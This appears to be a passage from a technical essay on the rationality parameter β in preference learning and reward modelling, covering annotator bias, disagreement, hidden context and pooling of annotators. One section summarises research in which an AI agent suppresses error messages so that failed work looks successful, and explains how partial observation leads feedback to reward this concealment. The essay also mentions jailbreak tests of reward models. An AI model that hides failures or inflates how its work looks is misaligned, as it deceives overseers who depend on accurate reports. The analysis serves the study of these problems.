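At the minimum, the pull of the single label equals the combined pull of the other three:

0.9σ(−0.9d) = 0.3σ(0.1d).

The solution is d ≈ 1.68, so the fitted reward is higher for the unbiased answer. With β = 1 for all four labels, the solution is d = −log 3 ≈ −1.10, and any other constant β gives d = −(log 3)/β.

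The sign of d depends on which answer's labels have the larger total β, because each label pulls on d with a force of β/2 at d = 0. In the example, the total is 0.9 for the unbiased answer's labels and 0.3 for the biased labels, so the unbiased answer wins. With nine biased labels, the totals would be equal.

The same condition explains why the results worsened as biased labels became more common, even though the judge stayed the same. Suppose the judge scores the unbiased answer at 0.49 and the biased one at 0.51. This ranking is correct, and with k = 30 and θ = 0.4 the values of β are 0.063 and 0.036. The first is 1.8 times the second, so one unbiased label outweighs one biased label but not three.

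It also explains a result that Horter and colleagues cite against letting β depend on the question alone. On BRU, the model gave 9.4 percent unbiased answers when β depended only on the question, no better than with β = 1, and 54.6 percent when β depended only on the answer. A positive β that is the same for both choices can never reverse the majority on a pair. The test had a biased majority on every question, so a β that depended only on the question had almost no chance of success. Such a β can still be useful when hard questions lead to random mistakes and easier ones determine the shared rewards, as in the example of facts and length.

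### Lower β is not the same as lower weight

Horter and colleagues describe their method as giving biased labels less weight. A developer could do this literally by keeping β = 1 and multiplying each label's loss by a weight w. When the reward gap is 0, the gradient of a label's loss with respect to the gap has size β/2 under their method and w/2 under literal weighting, so β = 0.1 and w = 0.1 have the same effect. The two methods diverge as the gap grows.

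| | β = 1, w = 1 | β = 0.1, w = 1 | β = 1, w = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull of one label at a gap of 0 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Pull of one label when the gap already favours its choice by 5 | 0.007 | 0.038 | 0.0007 |
| Fitted gap for one label, with a penalty of 0.05 × gap² | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Fitted gap for labels split 3 to 1, without a penalty | 1.1 | 11.0 | 1.1 |

The last row shows a limit of lowering β. If all four labels on a pair have β = 0.1, a 3-to-1 split produces a gap of (log 3)/0.1, or about 11. A β this low implies annotators so noisy that they would agree 75 percent of the time only if the difference were very large. The pair that the developer trusts least therefore gets the largest gap. Giving all four labels a weight of 0.1 instead leaves the fitted gap at 1.1 and reduces the pair's influence on the rest of the reward model.

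This can happen with the settings from the CogBias experiment. For the pair with scores of 0.49 and 0.51, three biased labels and one unbiased label imply a gap of about 11.6 in favour of the biased answer. The judge was almost undecided about this pair, yet the fitted gap is ten times as large as it would be with β = 1.

Training may never reach such a gap, because the combined pull at the start is only about 0.02 and Horter and colleagues made three passes over the data at a low learning rate. Their choice of β therefore probably worked much like a weight in practice. The third row of the table shows the same effect for a penalty on large gaps. The difference between β and a weight would matter more with longer training, weaker regularization or a higher learning rate.

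Whether to lower β or the label's weight depends on what the developer believes about the label. If the annotator faintly perceives a real difference, lowering β is correct, and a consistent majority of such labels indicates a large gap. If the label is probably irrelevant to the reward, lowering its weight is safer. Lowering β also reduces the label's influence when the answers' rewards depend on other, more reliable comparisons, as they do when careful and careless annotators judge the same items.

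### Probabilities that do not add up to 1

In a model of choice, the probabilities of choosing A and choosing B must add up to 1. The Bradley–Terry formula guarantees this when both choices have the same β. Horter and colleagues' β depends on which answer the annotator chose, so the guarantee fails. With the values from the example, β = 0.9 for the unbiased answer, β = 0.1 for the biased one and d = 1.68, the formula gives

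P(unbiased) = σ(0.9 × 1.68) = 0.82,

P(biased) = σ(−0.1 × 1.68) = 0.46.

The total is 1.28. No annotator can behave this way, so the method is a rule for weighting labels. It cannot be used to predict how often people will pick the biased answer, and the usual statistical guarantees for maximum likelihood do not apply. The same is true of *β-DPO*'s per-example rule, because its scale also depends on which answer won.

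A developer who wants to model systematic mistakes properly can let the chance of a reversed answer vary with the comparison. Xu, Ye and colleagues take this general approach in *When Human Preferences Flip*, using a version of DPO with an instance-dependent loss that allows for flipped preferences. A developer can also use Crowd-BT's formula with a reversal rate for each question instead of each annotator.

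Suppose annotators reverse their true preference 80 percent of the time on some question, and 25 percent of the labels favour the unbiased answer. Then σ(d) = 0.92 and d ≈ 2.4. Most labels on a misleading question can thus favour the biased answer while the labels still provide evidence for the right one, and the two probabilities add up to 1. But the rate of reversal is hard to estimate, because from the labels alone, a question that 80 percent of people get backwards looks like one on which most people prefer the other answer.

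### Overruling the annotator

Horter and colleagues acknowledge that their method could be called paternalistic, because it discounts people's choices when a language model labels them as biased. They reply that they reinterpret choices only where long-running psychological research has shown that people choose less rationally. They add that mental shortcuts may help people who have to decide quickly, but should not be built unexamined into a language model whose users may question its advice little.

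The reply is persuasive for a question like the Linda problem, because the annotator was trying to say which description is more probable and the laws of probability determine the answer. Even here, someone may have understood "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, in which case the choice was reasonable. The reply is weaker where a supposed bias can also reflect what a person cares about. BRU includes the sunk cost fallacy, the tendency to continue something because of what one has already spent on it. A person who finishes a dull course after paying for it may be making this mistake, or may dislike leaving things unfinished.

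The formula applies to every comparison the judge scores, not only those involving well-established mistakes, and someone has to check whether the scores are right. A developer can do this with questions whose answers are known, but has little need for human preferences on those questions. Human preferences matter most on questions of tone, taste or values, which have no answer key for calibrating the judge or choosing the threshold.

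Horter and colleagues define the preference they are looking for as the one a person would express without the bias. A developer could test for this on a sample of comparisons by pointing out the suspected mistake to the annotators and asking them to choose again. If most of them change their answers, they have endorsed the correction. If they keep their original answers, the low β was probably the judge's error.

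## The view that disagreement should not be described as noise

Developers usually measure choices against one shared reward, whether they use one β for everyone or a separate β for each annotator or comparison. Critics of this approach doubt that all annotators are trying to follow the same reward. Annotators may want different things, hold false beliefs about what they are judging, use a standard other than total reward, or find neither option better.

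### Majorities that no β can fit

Suppose three annotators never make mistakes. From best to worst, the first ranks three answers A, B, C; the second ranks them B, C, A; and the third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

When β is positive, the Bradley–Terry model gives an answer more than a 50 percent chance of being chosen only if it has the higher reward. To fit the three majorities, A would need a higher reward than B, B a higher reward than C, and C a higher reward than A, which is impossible. Using a separate positive β for every comparison doesn't help, because β changes how often people pick the answer with the higher reward but not which answer that is. Giving some annotators a negative β doesn't help either, because that only reverses the ranking. If the rewards rank the answers A, B, C, the second annotator's ranking is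 neither this order nor its reverse. A β that could change sign with each judgment would fit all the data, but only by encoding each person's choices.

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) analyse a cycle like this one, with majorities of two thirds, in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*. The log-odds around it add up to 3 log 2, while reward gaps around any cycle add up to 0. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three answers the same reward, as it would if the annotators had chosen at random.

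More detailed reward models can make the problem worse. A model that cannot distinguish two answers has to give them the same reward, which loses information, but distinguishing them creates more comparisons to fit, and some of these may form cycles. In experiments on synthetic data and three real datasets, Dong and colleagues often found the lowest total loss at an intermediate level of detail.

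### Hidden context and the Borda count

Even without cycles, pooling can produce a ranking that few people would endorse. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a comparison but is not an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity or the instructions they followed. In the paper's example, a chatbot helps students apply to college, and most of its users come from high-income families. These users slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The reward model learns to give information about the grant a low score, although a minority of users badly need it.

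Siththaranjan and colleagues prove which ranking the standard method produces. Let p(A, B) be the share of annotators who prefer A to B, and suppose that every pair is compared equally often. Setting the derivative of the Bradley–Terry loss to zero gives, for each option A,

Σ σ(β(r(A) − r(B))) = Σ p(A, B),

where both sums run over all the other options B. The left side is larger for options with higher rewards. The fitted rewards therefore rank options by the average share of comparisons they win. This is the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each candidate by how many rivals the voters rank below it. The β that the developer assumes rescales the rewards but cannot change their order.

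The Borda ranking is the same as the ranking by reward when all annotators share one reward function, but it can differ from the ranking by average reward when they don't. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with summaries of three lengths and three equally common types of people.

| Type | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
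| Likes long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Likes short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Medium has the lowest average reward. Whether it wins the Borda count depends on the annotators' actual β, which is the same for all three types here.

| Actual β | Comparisons won by medium | Comparisons won by short, and equally by long |
|---|---|---|
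| 0.5 | 47.6% | 51.2% |
| 1 | 50.3% | 49.8% |
| 2 | 58.8% | 45.6% |
| 5 | 66.2% | 41.9% |

So more consistent annotators make the result worse. At β = 0.5, people with a slight preference for medium often choose something else, while people with a strong preference for long or short rarely do, so strong preferences have more effect on the totals. At β = 5, nearly everyone chooses their favourite of each pair, so a slight preference counts almost as much as a strong one. This removes most of the errors from which the reward model could learn how much people cared. *The Sign Estimator* likewise finds that standard fitting can give weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little.

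The Borda ranking also depends on which options developers include. In another example by Shirali and colleagues, raising a third option's share of the sampled alternatives from 2 to 4 percent reverses the order of the other two, and collecting more data does not correct this. They found a real case in a survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric car for their next purchase. The Borda count ranked the third of the four answers first, although it was the second or third choice of each political group. A modest change in how often each alternative appeared put a different answer first.

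Describing disagreement as noise is sometimes adequate. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the learned ranking of options matches their ranking by average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent across options and follow the same, reasonably well-behaved distribution for each option. Information about the Pell Grant violates this condition because opinions about it vary much more than opinions about most other content.

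In general, no algorithm can recover the ranking by average utility from anonymous comparisons. Suppose 60 percent of annotators prefer A by 1 unit of utility, 40 percent prefer B, and nobody makes mistakes. A has the higher average utility if the minority prefers B by 1 unit, and B has the higher average if the minority prefers it by 10, but the labels are the same in both cases.

Average reward is not obviously the right target. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that it could be dangerous to cater to the people with the most extreme preferences. Averaging also requires everyone's rewards to be in the same unit. Shirali and colleagues use the same choice curve for every type of annotator, so a more careful type gets larger rewards and counts for more in the average. Their alternative to a single reward function therefore still assumes that all annotators are equally rational.

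### A range of values for each answer

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that a reward model should estimate a distribution of values for each answer instead of one number. In one version, the model gives each answer a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²)).

This is close to Thurstone's original model, in which every specimen had its own spread. It also has the form of a slope that changes with the comparison. It differs in how developers use the spread. They can treat a large spread as a sign that people may disagree about the answer, and then examine that answer or avoid it.

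The researchers tested this on a public dataset in which half of the comparisons asked which answer was more helpful and the other half asked which was less harmful. The reward models were not given information about which question the annotator had answered. The researchers used jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and measured how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one.

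| Training data and method | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only, standard | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only, standard | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, distributional | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both, distributional and cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious version scores an answer by the bottom 1 percent of its distribution. An answer that is helpful but dangerous has a wide distribution and so gets a low score. Without this rule, the distributional model did worse than the standard one, so the benefit came from caution and not from the distribution alone. But people don't always want caution. In the summaries example, the lowest value any type gives is 0 for short, 1 for medium and 0 for long, so a cautious system would again choose medium.

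The method also detected, without extra labels, that the data mixed two objectives. The share of variation in value that the text could explain was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two combined. However, the formula assumes that the values of A and B vary independently, which is doubtful when the same person judges both. Someone who values one answer for its accuracy will probably value other accurate answers too.

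### Hidden types and the limits of pairs

Anonymous pairwise choices cannot reveal such correlations. In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026) model people's values for the options as jointly normal. They prove that with three or more options, infinitely many combinations of averages and correlations give the same probabilities for every pair. In the simplest case, all options have the same average value, and every pair splits 50 to 50 whatever the correlations are.

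Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, prove a similar result for types of annotator. They assume that each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features of the answer. Suppose half of the population has weights w and the other half has the opposite weights, −w. If the reward gap between two answers is d for the first half, the pooled probability is

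½σ(d) + ½σ(−d) = ½.

Two camps of annotators with opposite values produce the same data as a population that chooses at random. This holds even with infinitely many annotators, if each makes only one choice between two answers and nothing else identifies which camp they belong to.

Asking people to choose the best of three answers can distinguish opposed camps from random choice. Suppose the answers have rewards 2, 0 and −2 for one camp and the reverse for the other. If everyone chooses with β = 1, the two extreme answers each get 44 percent of the choices and the middle answer gets 12 percent. If everyone chose at random, each answer would get a third. The general result, which Chidambaram and colleagues take from econometrics, requires that the features vary enough across answers, that people's weights be independent of the answers they see, and that very extreme weights be rare enough.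 Their proof also covers only rewards that are linear in known features.

In a test with simulated personalities, two of which were exact opposites, the researchers trained a separate model for each type their algorithm inferred. The best of these models predicted the choices of the two opposed personalities with 58 percent accuracy after training on choices among three answers, and with 52 and 55 percent after training on pairs. When the true types were known, the models reached 76 and 77 percent. Three-way choices therefore improved accuracy but left it well below the level reached with known types.

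The approach can also require a lot of data. For the normal model, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues show that the number of three-way rankings must grow roughly with the square of the number of options, and that halving the permitted error requires about four times as many rankings. Every answer to every question is a separate option, so developers would need a model that generalizes across answers before they could apply the approach to language models.

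### Personal reward models with a few shared dimensions

Developers can avoid the problem of anonymous data by recording who made each comparison. Chidambaram and colleagues note that enough varied comparisons from one person determine that person's weights, but the number needed grows with the number of features. A reward model with thousands of features would require thousands of comparisons from each person.

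Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, describes a way to reduce this number. A large set of comparisons from many people is used to learn a few reward functions, V₁ to V_K, that capture the main ways in which people differ. Each person n then needs only K weights:

r_n(A) = w_n1 V₁(A) + … + w_nK V_K(A).

Freedman reports Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that ten comparisons can be enough to estimate a new user's weights. But this depends on having a large initial dataset and on the new user differing from others along dimensions the dataset already contains.

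β can still matter when a model gives each annotator personal weights. Weights of any size can absorb differences in consistency, but one such method fixes β at 1 and requires each person's weights to be positive and add up to 1. Suppose the dimensions are accuracy and brevity, and an annotator cares only about accuracy but has β = 0.5. Weights of 1 and 0 would match her priorities but predict more consistent choices than she makes. If the two qualities vary independently and equally, a least-squares fit to her log-odds gives weights of 0.75 and 0.25, so the assumption of equal rationality makes her inconsistency look like a preference for brevity.

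In Freedman's system, each personal reward model ranks the candidate answers and a voting rule picks the winner, which avoids adding up scores that may be in different units. An annotator's β then has no direct effect on how much their vote counts, provided it does not distort their ranking. The drawback is that strong and weak preferences count equally, as they nearly did for the very consistent annotators in the summaries example. Freedman has so far tested the system only with simulated annotators.

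Sometimes a single model has to serve everyone. For this case, Shirali and colleagues show that a pair of comparisons from the same person is enough to correct DPO approximately. Their exact method, however, needs an answer from every type of annotator on every comparison, and it learns only from comparisons on which all types agree. They prove that no exact loss of this kind can use the remaining comparisons.

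### Annotators who see only part of what happened

People with identical values can still prefer the worse option if they misunderstand what they are judging. In *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024), an AI agent installs software and the annotator sees only a log. The agent can run the installation normally, which logs any errors, or suppress the error messages. If the log shows no error, the annotator doesn't know whether the installation failed or the agent never attempted it.

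Suppose not attempting the installation is worth 0, a visible failure −5 and a hidden failure −6, because nobody can fix a problem they don't know about. An annotator who sees a clean log and thinks that a hidden failure and no attempt are equally likely values the log at −3. This annotator prefers the hidden failure to the visible one 88 percent of the time with β = 1 and 98 percent of the time with β = 2. A more rational annotator therefore rewards concealment more reliably, and no positive β makes the annotator choose the visible failure more often than the hidden one. With these rewards, the annotator would favor the visible failure only if they thought the probability of a hidden failure was above five sixths.

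Lang and colleagues distinguish two faults that can result from training on such feedback. In "deceptive inflating", the agent makes its work look better than it is. In "overjustification", the agent sacrifices real value to correct an unfavourable impression, for example by producing long logs that the user doesn't want. They prove that if each course of events always produces the same observations, and standard training leads to worse behaviour than the best possible, the agent must show at least one of these faults compared with the best behaviour.

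The proposed remedy multiplies β by the gap in expected reward given the annotator's beliefs, instead of the gap in actual reward. A developer who knows those beliefs can then infer the actual rewards from the annotator's comparisons. For example, suppose the annotator thinks a clean log is equally likely to mean a hidden failure or that the installation was not attempted. If the annotator values the clean log at −3, and other comparisons show that not attempting the installation is worth 0, then a hidden failure must be worth −6.

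This doesn't always work, because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. The annotator's choices therefore show only a weighted average of the values of these two cases. If the annotator considers both cases equally likely, values of 5 and 5 fit the data as well as −1 and 11. An agent trained on the second pair could learn to suppress errors, and more comparisons of the same logs would not rule that pair out.

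Developers also have to find out what annotators believe. Lang and colleagues prove that small mistakes in the belief model cause only small mistakes in the inferred rewards, but their proof requires that no such ambiguity remains. Their model also assumes that annotators assign probabilities to entire sequences of events. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, consider this unrealistic and describe beliefs in terms of features instead. In an early experiment, annotators thought a simulated robot hand had grasped a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. If developers know this, they can treat the positive feedback as evidence that people value grasping, and stop rewarding the robot for placing its hand in front of the ball.

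Lang and Forré assume that the value of an outcome is a sum of feature values, weighted by how strongly each feature is present. Feedback then determines all the true values if the feature combinations annotators believe they see are varied enough that every possible combination can be built from them. For example, if annotators never suspect hidden errors, a developer cannot learn from their feedback how bad a hidden error is. One case in which they think a hidden error is 50 percent likely can be enough, because their rating drops by half the amount that the error would lower the outcome's value. Lang and Forré analyse annotators who report their ratings exactly, so their main results do not establish how many noisy comparisons a developer would need. They suggest using large pretrained models to build the model of annotators' beliefs, but call this preliminary.

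### Judging by something other than total reward

Annotators who see everything can also judge by a different standard from the one in the formula. Suppose a player loses 1 point for every step before reaching an exit. In one clip, the player starts ten steps away and walks three steps towards the exit. In another, the player starts three steps away and walks three steps in the wrong direction. Both clips have a total reward of −3, so the Bradley–Terry model predicts an even split at every β. Most people would probably prefer the first clip because the player acts sensibly.

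A model based on regret can explain this preference. Regret is the reward a player loses by not playing optimally. It is 0 in the first clip. In the second, the player has used three steps and now needs six more, for a total of nine instead of three, so the regret is 6. Replacing total reward with regret in the formula requires no additional answers from annotators, but the developer has to work out the best play from each position, which depends on the reward function the developer is still trying to learn.

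Other errors go in a fixed direction. If annotators tend to favour the answer on the left of the screen, a developer can add a constant b to the log-odds of that answer:

P(left preferred to right) = σ(β(r(left) − r(right)) + b).

Randomly swapping the positions makes b easy to estimate. A tendency to favour long answers is harder to correct, because the labels look the same whether annotators are biased towards length or actually value it. Lang and colleagues point to earlier work showing that a system cannot use behaviour alone to learn both what people value and how they choose, unless it makes further assumptions.

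Psychologists have also found that the value people attach to an option depends on what they compare it with. In *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model*, De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues built a fast approximation to a cognitive model of these context effects and fitted it to human data. On large datasets of human choices, it gave significantly better inferences than existing variants of the Bradley–Terry model. This is direct evidence that a better model of how people choose can improve inferences about their preferences, although developers first need data to fit that model.

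### Options that cannot be compared

An annotator choosing between a frank answer and a kind one may think that neither is better overall without thinking that they are equally good. If they were equally good, a small improvement to the frank answer should make it the better one. But she may clearly prefer the improved frank answer to the original and still be unable to choose between the improved answer and the kind one. A single β cannot describe this, because it would have to be high for the two frank answers and near 0 for a frank answer and the kind one. Setting β to 0 for the difficult pair would fit her choices but would imply that she cannot tell the answers apart.

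Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, show that forced choices can hide why annotators disagree. Suppose 70 percent of anonymous labels favour A. Each annotator may have a 70 percent chance of choosing A, or 70 percent may always prefer A and the rest always prefer B, or 40 percent may prefer A while the rest have no preference and toss a coin. These populations produce the same labels, but the first calls for averaging out the noise, the second for personalizing the model, and the third for asking people for more information.

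Letting annotators abstain shows how many have no preference, but separating lasting disagreement from momentary noise requires other data, such as answers to repeated questions. Estimating the share of people with no preference on one question to within 0.1, with 95 percent confidence, takes about 185 answers under a standard bound used by Saravanan and colleagues. Collecting that many for every question would be very expensive, so a developer would probably do it only for a sample of questions.

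In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) let annotators label two options as incomparable, and they infer a reward with several dimensions. This makes the model harder to fit. The standard Bradley–Terry loss is convex in the reward gap, so the loss at the midpoint of two gaps is never higher than the average of the losses at those gaps. Drago and colleagues prove that no model meeting their requirements for several objectives has a loss that is convex in this way.

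With two objectives, such as frankness and kindness, the loss can fail to be convex. People are likely to call two answers incomparable if the first is much franker and the second much kinder, or the reverse. Halfway between these cases, the answers are equally frank and equally kind, and people are less likely to call them incomparable. The loss for that label is therefore higher at the midpoint than at either end. Because convexity can fail, Drago and colleagues' bound on the learned model's error includes a term that does not vanish as training continues.

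### The reply in favour of a single β

A defender of a single β can accept all these examples and still prefer to use one in practice, because developers can fit an ordinary reward model to anonymous comparisons with one answer per person. The alternatives require annotators' identities, choices among three answers, knowledge of what annotators believed, or the option to abstain. Richer models can also introduce new errors. Developers who use an incorrect belief model may attribute views that the annotators don't hold, and those who fit a personal reward model to very few answers may treat random variation as a real preference.

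The simple model correctly assumes that people make more mistakes when two options are close in value, and Freedman attributes its success in practice to this. A lower fitted β can also absorb part of the systematic error, as Ghosal and colleagues found for two of the three biases they simulated.

Developers also do not have to believe that the fitted number measures noise. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) fits a scale but does not assume that it recovers annotation noise, since disagreement can come from vague tasks or legitimate differences in preference. On this reading, β is a setting that helps a model predict and generalize, and the objection to calling disagreement noise is about terminology.

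The proofs about anonymous pairs also weaken the critics' case somewhat. If such data look the same whether annotators form two opposed camps or choose at random, the data are not evidence that the camps exist. Someone who wants to replace β with hidden types needs evidence beyond those labels.

This defence is strongest when data are scarce, because a simple model with a known flaw can then outperform a model without that flaw that developers cannot estimate reliably. It weakens as the dataset grows, because more comparisons reduce random error but do not change which ranking the standard method estimates. Even with unlimited data from consistent annotators, the reward model in the summaries example still ranks medium first, and lowering β does not correct that ranking. Similarly, if a person reliably prefers a hidden failure to a visible one, a lower β makes the system less confident in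 the wrong conclusion that the hidden failure is better, but cannot correct it.

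## How much error comes from treating unequal annotators as equal

When all annotators share one reward function and differ only in β, the error can be calculated exactly because it comes only from assuming equal rationality. Its size depends mostly on which annotators judge which pairs. If every annotator judges the same mix of pairs, using a single β distorts the reward gaps but keeps the options in the right order, whereas it can reverse the order if different annotators judge different pairs.

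### Large gaps shrink

Developers usually pool the preferences of many annotators into one likelihood and drop the record of who made each choice. *PEBS* (2026), which studies differences in how annotators use a 0–100 rating scale, points out that this fits an average rater who matches no individual. The same problem occurs when annotators differ in β.

Take a careful annotator with β = 3 and a careless one with β = 0.5, who judge every pair equally often. When the reward gap is Δ, the pooled probability of choosing the better option is

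p(Δ) = ½σ(3Δ) + ½σ(0.5Δ).

An average of two logistic curves with different slopes is not a logistic curve. A developer who assumes β = 1 and fits each pair separately estimates the reward gap as log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the fraction of comparisons that favor the first option.

| True gap | Careful annotator correct | Careless annotator correct | Pooled | Fitted gap | Fitted gap ÷ true gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
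| 0.1 | 57.4% | 51.2% | 54.3% | 0.17 | 1.74 |
| 1 | 95.3% | 62.2% | 78.8% | 1.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 99.8% | 73.1% | 86.4% | 1.85 | 0.93 |
| 4 | over 99.9% | 88.1% | 94.0% | 2.76 | 0.69 |
| 8 | over 99.9% | 98.2% | 99.1% | 4.70 | 0.59 |

Raising the true gap from 1 to 4 multiplies the fitted gap by only 2.1. For very small gaps, σ(z) is close to ½ + z/4, so the pooled data behave as if β were 1.75, the average of the two annotators' values. For very large gaps, the careful annotator makes practically no mistakes, so nearly all the errors come from the careless one. The fitted gap then grows by only 0.5 for each unit of true gap, so no single β fits both small and large gaps.

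The shrinkage is worse if the careless annotator is a spammer, with β = 0 instead of 0.5. The pooled share of correct choices then cannot exceed 75 percent, so the fitted gap cannot exceed log 3, or about 1.1, however much better one option is.

For any three options, the two smaller fitted gaps must also add up to the largest, which is why no reward model could fit the cycle that Dong and colleagues analyse. With rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the choices imply a gap of 1.31 for each neighbouring pair, or 2.62 in total, but a gap of only 1.85 when the best and worst options are compared directly. No rewards can therefore match these data exactly, even though the majority favours the better option in every pair. The best fit puts neighbouring options 1.10 apart. It predicts 75 percent correct choices on the close pairs, where annotators get 79 percent right, and 90 percent on the wide pair, where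 they get 86 percent right.

In this example the compromise restores the right proportions because the options are evenly spaced. But with true rewards of 0, 1 and 5, the fitted rewards are 0, 1.22 and 3.75, so the second gap is about twice as large as the first when it should be four times as large.

A developer would have trouble noticing these errors. For the evenly spaced options, a test at the usual 5 percent significance level would need roughly 800 comparisons of the same three options to detect the misfit four times out of five, but language-model datasets rarely contain more than a few judgments of any one pair.

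The fitted rewards keep the options in the right order because every annotator with a positive β is more likely to pick the better option, and more likely still when the gap is larger. The average probability across annotators therefore also rises with the gap. With balanced comparisons, the fitted rewards rank options in the same order as the Borda count. The better of two options has the higher win probability against every rival, so it gets the higher fitted reward. This may partly explain why separate constants improved accuracy so little on face ages, where the test measured only order.

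Pooling annotators' answers is hard to undo. On a single pair, a pooled share of 78.8 percent could come from the careful and the careless annotator or from two identical annotators with β = 1.31. Shirali and colleagues prove more generally that, without information about who answered, no method that minimizes an average loss over the data can consistently estimate how much the reward gap varies between annotators. Developers who may want to correct for unequal rationality later therefore need to keep annotator identifiers.

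### The order can reverse

Now let the two annotators judge different pairs. Option A has a reward of 1, B has 2 and C has 0. The careful annotator compares only A with C, and the careless one only B with C.

| Comparison | Annotator's β | True gap | Better option chosen | Fitted gap, assuming β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A with C | 3 | 1 | 95% | 3 |
| B with C | 0.5 | 2 | 73% | 1 |

The fitted rewards are A = 3, B = 1 and C = 0, so A now ranks above B. The reward model predicts that people will prefer A to B 88 percent of the time, but the careful annotator would prefer B 95 percent of the time and the careless one 62 percent. In general, the order reverses whenever the ratio of the two annotators' constants (here 6) is greater than the ratio of the two true gaps (here 2).

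This error can't be detected from the data, because the fitted rewards reproduce both observed percentages exactly. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind only makes the wrong order look more certain. Changing the assumed β rescales the rewards of A and B together, so their order stays wrong.

Direct comparisons of A with B help, but a pooled fit may need many of them. With 1,000 comparisons for each of the other two pairs, B moves ahead of A after about 245 direct comparisons if the careful annotator makes them, or about 905 if the careless annotator does.

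The developer needs less overlap between annotators if it fits a constant for each, because it can estimate the ratio of the constants from a shared pair. The careless annotator would choose A over C 62 percent of the time, which is a log-odds of 0.5. The careful annotator's log-odds for the same pair is 3, so the ratio is one sixth. Dividing the careless annotator's log-odds of 1 for B over C by one sixth gives 6, which is twice the 3 for A over C, as it should be. If the 73 percent for B over C is already well established, about 80 comparisons of A with C by the careless annotator are enough to put the 62 and 73 percent roughly two standard errors apart, on average.

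Yamagata, Oberkofler and colleagues (2024), in *Relatively Rational*, estimate rewards and rationality parameters jointly in this way, with no calibration data. They conclude from a theoretical analysis that assuming equal rationality makes the estimated rewards inaccurate. They also tested the joint method in an action-advice setting, where agents used the learned rewards to build their policies (rules for choosing actions), and it performed better than its competitors. This is useful evidence because the test concerned what agents did with the rewards, not only how well the rewards fitted the answers. It is less clear how much the method would help with language models, where two annotators may never judge the same answer.

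### Specialists and their questions

A sensible policy for collecting data can produce a reversal like the one in the example. *The Expertise Problem* (Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022) explores better ways of choosing which person to ask when expertise is uneven. Asking the right specialist makes the individual labels more accurate. But if programmers judge all the programming questions and general annotators judge everything else, β varies with the subject.

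Treating annotators as equal doesn't change the ranking of answers within a subject if annotators of the same kind judge all of them. It can change the ranking when a reward model applies what it learned in one subject to another. Suppose everyone values a clear explanation at 2 and fast code at 1. Programmers with β = 3 compare answers that differ only in how fast the code runs, and general annotators with β = 0.5 compare answers that differ only in how clear the explanation is. The reward model learns 3 for speed and 1 for clarity. If one answer then has faster code and another has a clearer explanation, the reward model scores the one with faster code higher, although everyone prefers the one with the clearer explanation.

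Developers can avoid this and keep most of the benefit of specialists by sending a sample of each group's questions to the other group. The general annotators will do badly on the programming questions, which is what the developer needs to measure. But a general annotator may have a lower β on programming than on everyday conversation. If so, the overlap gives the wrong β for everyday conversation, and a model with one β per annotator would correct too much.

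### Careful answers that count too little

Even where the order survives, a single β wastes information. For a small gap d, annotator j picks the better option with probability of about ½ + β_j d/4. With N answers, the pooled share of correct choices exceeds one half by the average of β times d/4, and its standard error is 1/(2√N). The signal is therefore

½ × d × √N × (average β)

standard errors. A developer who knew every constant would weight each answer by β_j, and the signal would become

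½ × d × √N × √(average of β²).

The number of comparisons needed depends on the square of the signal, so the pooled fit keeps a share of the available information equal to

(average β)² / (average of β²).

This share is 1 only if all the constants are equal.

| Annotators | Average β | Information kept | Comparisons needed, relative to the best weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| All alike | any positive value | 100% | 1 |
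| Constants spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 75% | 1.3 times |
| Half with β = 3, half with β = 0.5 | 1.75 | 66% | 1.5 times |
| Half with β = 1, half spammers | 0.5 | 50% | 2 times |
| 80% with β = 1, 20% with β = −1 | 0.6 | 36% | 2.8 times |
| Constants spread evenly from −1 to 1 | 0 | 0% | no number is enough |

On close pairs, deleting every answer from the careless annotator would keep 97 percent of the information, which is more than counting the careful and careless annotators alike would keep. The loss from counting them alike also depends on the true gap between the items compared. Liu and colleagues give the information in a comparison as σ(1 − σ) times the squared difference in features, and including β explicitly multiplies this by β². At a true gap of 1, the formula implies that counting both annotators alike keeps 49 percent of the information.

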